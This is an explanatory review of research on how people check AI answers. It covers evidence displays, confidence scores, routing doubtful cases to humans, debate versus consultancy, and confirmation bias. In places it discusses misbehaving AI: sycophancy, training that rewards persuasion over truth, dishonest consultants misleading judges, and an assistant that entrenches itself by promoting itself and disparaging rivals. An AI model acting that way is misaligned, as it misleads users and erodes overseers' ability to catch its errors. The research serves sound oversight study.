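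Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

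*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth:

> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models counted as only about 2.2 votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.39 for that panel, at which even an unlimited number of judges would count as less than 2.6 votes.

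One reason to show users the critiques instead of only a panel's verdict is that users can then check an objection themselves, even if only one checker raised it. If one checker out of five points out that the Millbrook table lists 14 deaths, the councillor can open the table and see that the other four missed it.

A user with two checkers also has to choose which flags to read. Suppose each checker finds 80% of the 50 false claims in the council's report and flags 2% of the true ones. If their errors are unrelated, a user who reads every claim that either checker flags would find 48 false claims, along with about 38 false alarms. Reading only the claims that both flag would turn up 32 false claims and almost no false alarms. The more their errors overlap, the closer both lists come to what one checker would flag alone.

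Checking an answer against a different source of evidence may help more than asking another model. A table of deaths, a test that runs the code or a theorem prover doesn't share a language model's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in sources, because a vote among models can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

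## What should the assistant show the user?

Suppose an assistant checks the claim that Millbrook's road deaths fell from 20 to 10, and finds the town's table, which lists 14. It could show the councillor that row of the table, explain how the row bears on the claim, give the verdict "inaccurate", add a confidence score, or do all of these. In several experiments, people who saw the AI's conclusions judged no better on average than people who saw only its evidence, and they judged worse when the AI was wrong. Showing everything may therefore not be the safest choice, even though the councillor can skip whatever isn't useful.

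### Measuring help

Researchers test an assistant by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Average accuracy can hide the assistant's effects in this comparison. Suppose people judge 100 claims, and the assistant is right about 50 and wrong about the other 50. Working alone, people judge 35 claims in each group correctly. With the assistant, they judge 42 correctly where it is right and 28 where it is wrong. Their accuracy is 70% both times, even though the assistant has prevented seven mistakes and caused seven others. Someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors is worse off with the assistant, because all seven new mistakes are AI errors they missed.

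This is why Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the assistant's verdict was right. They acknowledge that this split depends only on the final verdict, and a wrong verdict can come with good evidence. If the assistant found Millbrook's table but misread it, a councillor who looked at the row could still reach the right answer.

Other measures are easier to collect but less informative. One test of appropriate reliance is whether the share of an AI's answers that people accept is about the same as the share that are right. If 70% are right, someone who accepts 70% at random passes this test but judges only 58% of the answers correctly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Researchers also record how often people open the sources, and ask them how much they trust the assistant or how useful it is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* adds tests of whether people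 understand how the parts of an argument depend on one another, and whether they can find the step where an error began.

### Explanations and source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to fool readers. Each worker judged 20 claims, either alone or with one of four kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations, which included a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims.

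| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| One explanation for each side | – | 73% | 56% | – |

People's overall accuracy was almost the same with passages as with explanations, and they spent a minute and a half less per claim with explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim, and worse than chance. Showing the passages as well did not reliably fix this. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people then did worse on the claims where a single explanation would have been right.

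The people who resisted a wrong explanation had often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed both parts. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A newer model would presumably be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations might contain fewer contradictions for readers to notice.

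Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, found a similar pattern in a different task. They had an AI fill in a table with facts from three news articles about threatened animals. The facts included where a study took place and what it found. They replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, so that on average 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. In one article, for example, researchers used camera traps, and the wrong answer was drones with thermal cameras. The 162 participants judged each answer using either the full article, three paragraphs that a search program picked from it, or an AI's explanation.

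| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last two rows follow from the rows above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers that people detected is then:

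> (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.41. The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. But people with explanations missed about six in ten of the wrong answers, while people with the full article missed about one in four. The explanation group made up for most of this by accepting nearly all the right answers.

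Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they prompted that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It still explained the mistake in some of the wrong answers, but otherwise participants read a one-sided defence and took it for a check. The experiment shows that such a defence is dangerous, and a user who asks a chatbot to explain its own answer may get a similar one. It doesn't show that an explanation from an assistant told to look for faults would have the same effect.

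People shown the paragraphs rejected more right answers than people with the full article, probably because the paragraphs sometimes left out what was needed to confirm an answer. The kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy for short facts, such as a location, but it did for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. Similarly, a councillor could check the number of deaths from one row of a table, but might need the whole road report to judge a summary of it.

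People with explanations also had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table (5.4 out of 7) than people with the article (4.1) or paragraphs (4.3). They rated their help as more useful than people with the article did, although they caught far fewer errors.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

In these studies, people judged every item, even those the AI was very likely to get right. Jain and colleagues first asked whether people should judge every item. On their 1,918 test sentences, the AI checker was right more often than individual raters (87.7% vs. 75.1%), so replacing the AI with people would have lowered accuracy.

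On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, a method they call confidence-based hybridization. This produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone (10.8% of 280) and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

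They chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests the gain isn't due only to the choice of 0.62.

Routing also leaves many errors uncorrected. From the accuracy figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences where the AI was more confident, which no person would have reviewed.

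### Ten ways to show the same check

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. The checker's output has separate parts, so the researchers could show or hide each one:

- **Search results:** the queries, with links and short extracts from the pages.
- **Evidence:** the quotations that the AI had selected as relevant.
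- **Reasoning:** a list of the claims in the sentence, with an explanation of how the evidence bears on each.
- **Verdict:** "accurate" or "inaccurate", for the sentence and for any claims listed.
- **Confidence:** a label such as "low" and a percentage.

Different groups of raters saw different combinations, and one group worked without help. In the debate condition, raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Raters who saw the evidence always saw the search results too. "No clear change" in the table means the difference from unaided raters was small enough to be due to chance.

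| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
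| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84%, higher | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong cases.)

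Evidence alone was the only display that raised overall accuracy. It helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but losses when the AI was wrong largely cancelled out the gains. In those cases, the figures imply that accuracy fell to about 45%, compared with 61.5% for people without help.

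A plausible explanation is that people use a verdict as a shortcut, while quotations require them to judge for themselves. If the councillor sees only the row with 14 deaths, they have to compare it with the claim. If they also see "accurate" and an explanation, they may not look at the row at all. Warnings in the displays that verdicts were predictions and could be wrong didn't prevent this, nor did instructions to be critical of the assistant.

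Paying people to be careful didn't prevent it either. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences. People also took longer with every display than when working alone.

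The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table. The researchers compared nine displays with unaided work. Even if none had any effect, there would be up to a 20% chance that at least one would differ from unaided work as much as the evidence display did. Evidence was clearly better than debate or a verdict with a confidence score, but not clearly better than the other displays.

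The results also come from sentences chosen because the AI was unsure. Its verdict was wrong on about 40% of them, so following it was a bad policy. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the other displays did better than evidence alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers should consider which cases people will see before choosing a display. The best display for an assistant that shows users every claim may differ from the best one for an assistant that shows only the difficult claims.

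### When the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues next combined routing with the evidence display. People who had seen the evidence voted on the doubtful sentences, and the AI decided the rest. Accuracy reached 91.3%, but the experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice.

In a later round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, which suggests that practice mattered a lot. They were about as good as the earlier raters had been with evidence, and evidence no longer gave a clear improvement. Raters who saw the full output, with verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, reliably worse than unaided raters. When the researchers combined the raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% if the raters had no help and 90.5% if they had evidence.

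An assistant that helps a beginner may therefore no longer help the same person a few months later, and one that shows verdicts may hold that person back. A council officer who checks AI reports every week is more like the practised raters, while a councillor who does it once a year is more like the new ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that assistants could aim to teach their users, but they did not test this.

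### Highlighting suspect sentences

An assistant can also mark the parts of an answer that need checking and leave the checking to the user. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata et al., 2026) tested this with 100 AI answers about a fictional company, 63 of which contained deliberately inserted errors. Twelve people read the answers, with access to the company's documents, and took a multiple-choice quiz on what the documents said.

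Participants got 78.1% of the questions right without highlighting and 84.4% when a single colour marked suspect sentences. They got 87.5% with two colours, one for statements that contradicted the documents and one for statements the documents didn't support. When a short explanation of each problem was added, they got 86.9%, though they ranked this version as the most useful. Highlighting clearly helped, but the differences between the highlighted versions could be due to chance, especially with so few participants.

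People may also have checked less when they had explanations. They opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw two colours and 9 times when they saw explanations, although the evidence for a real difference is weak. Some said the explanations let them answer immediately or gave them the relevant extract. Skipping the document does no harm if the extract is accurate, but the user can't tell whether it is without opening the document.

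These explanations probably did no harm because the highlights were nearly always right. The model behind them, GPT-5, flagged every sentence with an inserted error and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. It had also written the answers, and real errors are harder to find. In another test, Kamei and colleagues deliberately mislabeled half of the answers. People scored 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the others. The two sets used different answers, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty, but the result suggests that bad highlights can cancel the benefit of good ones.

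Highlighting also affects how people read the rest of the answer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about each part of its answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the text without highlights. That assumption is especially risky when a model repeats the same error in every run, because highlights based on variation between runs wouldn't mark it. An assistant should therefore show which claims it has confirmed and which it hasn't checked.

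### Showing uncertainty

Highlights for likely errors and for uncertainty can look the same but give the user different information. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied uncertainty by having 192 people without medical jobs answer eight hard medical questions each, with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants could follow the AI's links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other groups saw it for each word, each reasoning step or the whole answer.

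None of this made people more accurate. Without uncertainty information, they were right 65.7% of the time, and with it between 61.7% and 64.8%, a difference that could be chance. But it changed how they worked:

- **Each word:** people agreed with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%.
- **Each reasoning step:** people checked less. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25.
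- **The whole answer:** people became less confident in their own answers, as they also did when they saw uncertainty for each step.

The display for reasoning steps was a diagram of arguments for and against the AI's main claim, each with its own score. Some people seem to have used it as a substitute for looking things up, even though it looks like a tool that would encourage careful thought. One said the AI had already summarized the key information.

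The scores were part of the problem. Models often give wrong answers high confidence scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select questions where the scores were good. The word scores came from the probability the model had given each word, which can be low just because several wordings would work. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Better scores might help people more.

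Even a well-calibrated score is useful only if people know what it means. In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Only eight people took part, but several switched between meanings during the same interview.

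Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one example of a chatbot's answer. Confidence labels and sources slightly changed how people rated the answer and the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether the labels helped anyone detect an error.

### Sources, and explanations that help

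The evidence for showing sources is more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources led people to rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, much as the evidence display did in Jain and colleagues' study. It adds that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help.

People also have to read the sources. In a review of earlier work, Warren and colleagues note that people often don't follow links but engage more with extracts shown in the display. Their interviewees asked for quotations tied to particular claims. So the assistant should show the councillor the row with 14 deaths next to the claim, with a link to the full table.

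Showing users the model's reasoning has had more mixed results. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong answers persuasive. As described earlier, Park and colleagues found that people who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors in the reasoning behind it.

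Explanations help in some settings. Kamei and colleagues cite a study in which explanations helped people detect unsupported statements but took extra time. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and others (2023), who argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In those experiments, people over-relied on the AI less when checking an explanation was easier than doing the task unaided.

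This suggests that whether an explanation helps or harms depends on whether it makes the claim easier to check. "The town's table, row 3, lists 14 deaths for the year after the change" saves the councillor a search and takes seconds to confirm. "Several sources indicate that the claim is broadly accurate" takes as much work to confirm as the original claim, so the councillor will probably just accept it. The order may matter too. Jain and colleagues cite research by Zana Buçinca and others (2021) showing that people over-rely on an AI less if they have to decide before seeing its decision. An assistant could show the row first and give its verdict only after the councillor has made a judgement.

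Almost all this research concerns factual errors, for which an assistant can point to a source. It has no source to cite for the premise missing from the council's argument. The closest substitute might be to write out the premise, "without the new limit, the town would have had 20 deaths again", and ask whether the councillor believes it. For the confused concept, the assistant might give the example of the street that feels secure but where cars regularly hit children. Both approaches leave the judgement to the user, but none of these experiments tested whether they work as well as quotations do for facts.

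### Why not simply follow the AI?

In Jain and colleagues' test, people who judged every sentence were less accurate than the AI, even with its help. This raises the objection to the whole approach that if the AI is more accurate than its user, the user would make fewer mistakes by accepting its verdicts than by judging.

Si and colleagues' figures show how strong this objection can become. When the AI was right, people scored 8 percentage points higher with explanations than with passages, but when it was wrong, they scored 19 points lower. If people kept behaving this way, explanations would give the better average once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 78% with passages, 84% with explanations, and 95% if they simply accepted the AI's verdict.

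Jain and colleagues accept much of this. They cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and others (2024), which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But they argue that people can judge some of the sentences without judging all of them. People made different mistakes from the AI, and their accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI. The best policy was therefore to follow the AI on most sentences and rely on people for the rest.

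This reply holds only if people do better than the AI on some cases and those cases can be recognised in advance. Jain and colleagues' checker met both conditions because its confidence was fairly well calibrated. Kim and colleagues' calibration tests showed that many models fail the second condition. With a better AI, there may be no cases where people do better. The checker was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and a current model might beat unaided people even on the sentences it was least sure about. For this reason, Jain and colleagues call the combination of human and AI strengths a "moving target".

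They also argue that human oversight requires people to contribute something. If an AI working alone always did better than an AI with a person, there would be little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. This is a good reason to look for ways people can contribute, but it doesn't show that such ways will continue to exist.

Comparing 95% with 78% doesn't settle whether the council should defer to the AI, because an AI's average accuracy covers many questions and the council has only one. The council may also know things the AI doesn't, such as that a bypass opened in Millbrook the same year. Deferring makes most sense for the kinds of routine facts on which the AI's accuracy has been measured, and least sense when the council has information of its own or when one mistake would be serious enough to justify opening the table.

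Someone also has to establish that the AI is more accurate. Jain and colleagues could do so because trained people had labelled all 1,918 sentences without relying on the AI's verdicts. They expect such labels to become harder to get as AI improves, and note that there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as moral ones. On those questions, nobody can calculate whether a user would do better by deferring to the AI.

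## What if the assistant argues for the wrong answer?

Even if following the AI usually helps, the council needs some protection for when the AI is both wrong and persuasive. The assistant may be mistaken, for instance because it read the campaign group's page and missed Millbrook's table. It may favour what its user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Or its training may have rewarded answers that raters approved of, whether or not they were correct. A councillor would struggle to detect any of this, since someone who could spot the error would have little need for the assistant. Asking the assistant to explain itself is a weak safeguard, because a model's explanation can be plausible without describing how it reached its answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

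Another approach is to bring in a second AI that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes.

### One question, three arrangements

Suppose the council asks whether Millbrook's figures show that the lower speed limit saved lives. In this invented case they don't, because a bypass opened in January of the same year and took traffic out of the town. An AI could still argue that the figures show the limit saved lives.

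In **consultancy**, a single adviser argues for one answer and the user questions it. The adviser cites the fall from 20 deaths to 14. When the councillor asks whether anything else changed, it replies that the town made no other change to its traffic rules, which is true but leaves out the bypass. According to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, because a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

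A **critic** attacks the adviser's answer by writing, "A bypass opened that year, so the limit may have had no effect." The councillor learns about the bypass, but nobody answers the critic. If the bypass had opened in late December, the objection would have almost no force, but the councillor might still accept it because nobody pointed this out.

In **debate**, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The first cites the fall in deaths, and the second brings up the bypass. The first claims the bypass opened only in December, and the second quotes the opening notice, dated 12 January. The councillor can settle that point by reading the notice.

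Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI as a way to train AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. If the person had heard only the objection about the passport, they would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

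### Why a lie might be harder to defend

The argument for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an opponent can refute a liar by revealing one thing that doesn't fit the liar's story. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a game in which two people see a photo of a cat and the judge doesn't, and the honest player usually won. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar says that the photo shows a dog in a field and the spot is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would continue above or below the spot. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which either player can reveal.

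Debate can also shrink a question that is too large for the judge. Suppose an AI states how many of the first million or so whole numbers are prime. It must also state how many primes are in each half of the range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which half. They divide that half the same way, and after 20 divisions only one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks single answers can handle the problems in a class called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which mathematicians believe is a much larger class. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because people aren't algorithms and real debaters aren't perfect.

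For debate to work in practice, the honest debater must be capable enough to find the flaw, and the judge needs some evidence that neither side can fake, such as a quotation that a program has checked. The judge must also be able to follow the debate and settle its last small step. Judges who hold a false belief must be willing to give it up, although people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. But if their opinion swings with every statement, the result depends on who speaks last.

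Some questions may not reduce to a smaller one that is easier to check. For example, the council can't settle what "safe" should mean by checking the date on a notice. Debate may also handle a conclusion badly when many weak pieces of evidence support it together, because a debate follows one line of argument.

### Judges who had not read the story

Early experiments with very short debates found no benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first success with human judges on a realistic task. Judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team. They could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single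 human consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken judgements after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Mistakes after debates often had a more fixable cause. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater had left out important evidence from the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

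When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. Judges who questioned a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Consultancy therefore looked safe only because GPT-4 was bad at misleading people.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories. To make the AI more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each argument and submit the one that a model rated most convincing. Human judges who hadn't read the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants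 made them less accurate. Persuasive skill seems to help the honest debater more than the dishonest one, probably because the story contains better evidence for the true answer.

Both experiments depend on judges who couldn't read the text. Even a dishonest debater had to tell them something about the story, and its opponent could tell them the rest. A councillor, however, can read Millbrook's report, and the benefit of debate is less clear when judges have the same information as the debaters. In that situation, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't consistently beat letting AI judges answer directly. In Jain and colleagues' study of factual claims, opposing arguments didn't clearly help human raters. The judges in the two story experiments also had no prior opinions about the stories, whereas councillors may have held views on speed limits for years.

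### Judges who already had an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with strong views on COVID-19, 34 who accepted the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI had sources to cite, and participants could ask it questions.

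Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was about 5 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Consultancy has large effects in both directions that the average doesn't show. The table shows how many people gave the right answer after talking to a consultant.

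| Person's first answer | Consultant argued for the right answer | Consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |

About half of the people who had been right changed their minds when a consultant argued against them, including about 60% of those with mainstream views. People who started with a wrong answer usually corrected it if the consultant was right. People often followed a capable adviser whether or not the adviser was right.

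The result also depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half of the time by design. Combining the rows, people answered correctly about 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% with a false one. If they behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79%, which is better than the 70% they achieved with debate. The two methods would score equally if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. Debate protects people better against a consultant that is often wrong or dishonest, but these results don't show that it would improve on a mostly reliable one.

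In the newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person read one debate, and the researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while with consultancy it was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

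The rise with debate is unlikely to be chance, but people who gave up their first opinion and guessed would also have gone from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, and with groups that small, the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be luck. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

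Pooling judges' votes may help more. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

### An adviser that is usually right

In a balanced test, people gain nothing by trusting the consultant, because it is wrong half of the time. Ordinary users, by contrast, know that the AI is usually right, so it is sensible for them to defer to it, but this habit also leads them to accept its errors. They have also often seen the AI's answer before they start to check it. Researchers call it "open consultancy" when the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses.

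*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation. Both used hard two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half began by reading AI-written arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer.

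| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People without AI | 55%, with no research | 73%, with online research |
| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI and the extra help | 73% | 73% |

Neither kind of extra help produced a reliable overall gain, and no group did better than someone who accepted every answer the AI gave. In the first experiment, people who only chatted with the AI did reliably worse than if they had accepted all its answers.

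Reading arguments for both answers made people follow the AI less. They were also more accurate on the questions it got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. But the probabilities people gave for their answers were less accurate. When an AI is right three times out of four, doubts that help people avoid its errors also make them less sure of its correct answers.

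Across both groups in the first experiment, people gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, or 38%. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI had switched to the right answer. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A deliberately deceptive AI might not give people these clues.

The second experiment shows why looking things up may not be enough. People became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and again after 20 minutes of research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what people already believe. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, quotes a participant who found nothing that disputed a wrong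 answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

That reasoning has some merit, because an answer is somewhat more likely to be right if a proper search turns up no objection. But most of the statements in a wrong answer can be true, so a person who looks them up one at a time will find a lot of support. A councillor who confirmed that Millbrook cut its limit, that deaths fell and that residents feel secure would be more convinced but still not know about the bypass. GPT-4's suggestions often didn't lead people to the flaw either. Experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions for questions it had got wrong were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

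The people who did their research without AI reached 73%, about the same as everyone else. This suggests that the AI's answer and people's own research added little to each other, perhaps because those who had seen the answer stopped looking for alternatives. The evidence is weak, because the group had only ten people, their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and Recchia and colleagues hadn't assigned people to it at random.

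Recchia and colleagues also offer a discouraging explanation for why people with an assistant did so well in Bowman and colleagues' trial. They reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone without anyone judging an argument, but it no longer helps once the AI knows everything the person knows. The wrong answers may also have taken more messages just because those questions were harder.

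Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a leading model. Their own experiments used models from 2023 and didn't include multi-round debate, so that comparison still hasn't been made.

### What checks the checker?

AI critics and debaters can be wrong. An AI that replaces the human judge can be wrong too, especially since models tend to favour their own output. Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, made no reliable difference to four other commercial models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

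*AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens when AI systems do most of the work of building tools that help people find the truth. The builders need a way to tell whether a tool is good. They can test code by running it and check a forecast by waiting for the event, but when an assistant clears up a confused concept, it is hard to tell whether the result is correct or only satisfying. People judge this badly in the moment, so training that rewards what they find helpful could produce assistants that persuade instead of inform. Human experts could judge better, but their time becomes relatively more expensive as everything else speeds up.

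Letting AI systems do the judging instead leads to what Forethought calls a regress problem. Small errors in the first systems might shrink as each one helps to build the next, or they might compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a checker wrongly approves 10% of bad answers, and developers use its verdicts to train a successor. If each successor catches half of the errors that the previous checker missed, the rate falls to 5% and then to 2.5%. If each successor instead repeats all the old mistakes and also approves 5% of the remaining bad answers, the rate rises to 14.5% and then to about 19%. The developers might not be able to tell which was happening, because their only measurements would come from the checkers.

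Forethought makes several suggestions but says it has no clear picture of the solution. One suggestion is to collect human judgements now, because this takes human time however fast AI develops. Cooper and colleagues' expert ratings of critiques are an example. Forethought also suggests studying how current tools fail, making tools open enough for outsiders to audit, and having organisations with good incentives publish evaluations of them. Public evaluations would also help with a related danger that Forethought calls trust lock-in, where a mediocre assistant that becomes popular early could keep its position by recommending itself and criticising its rivals.

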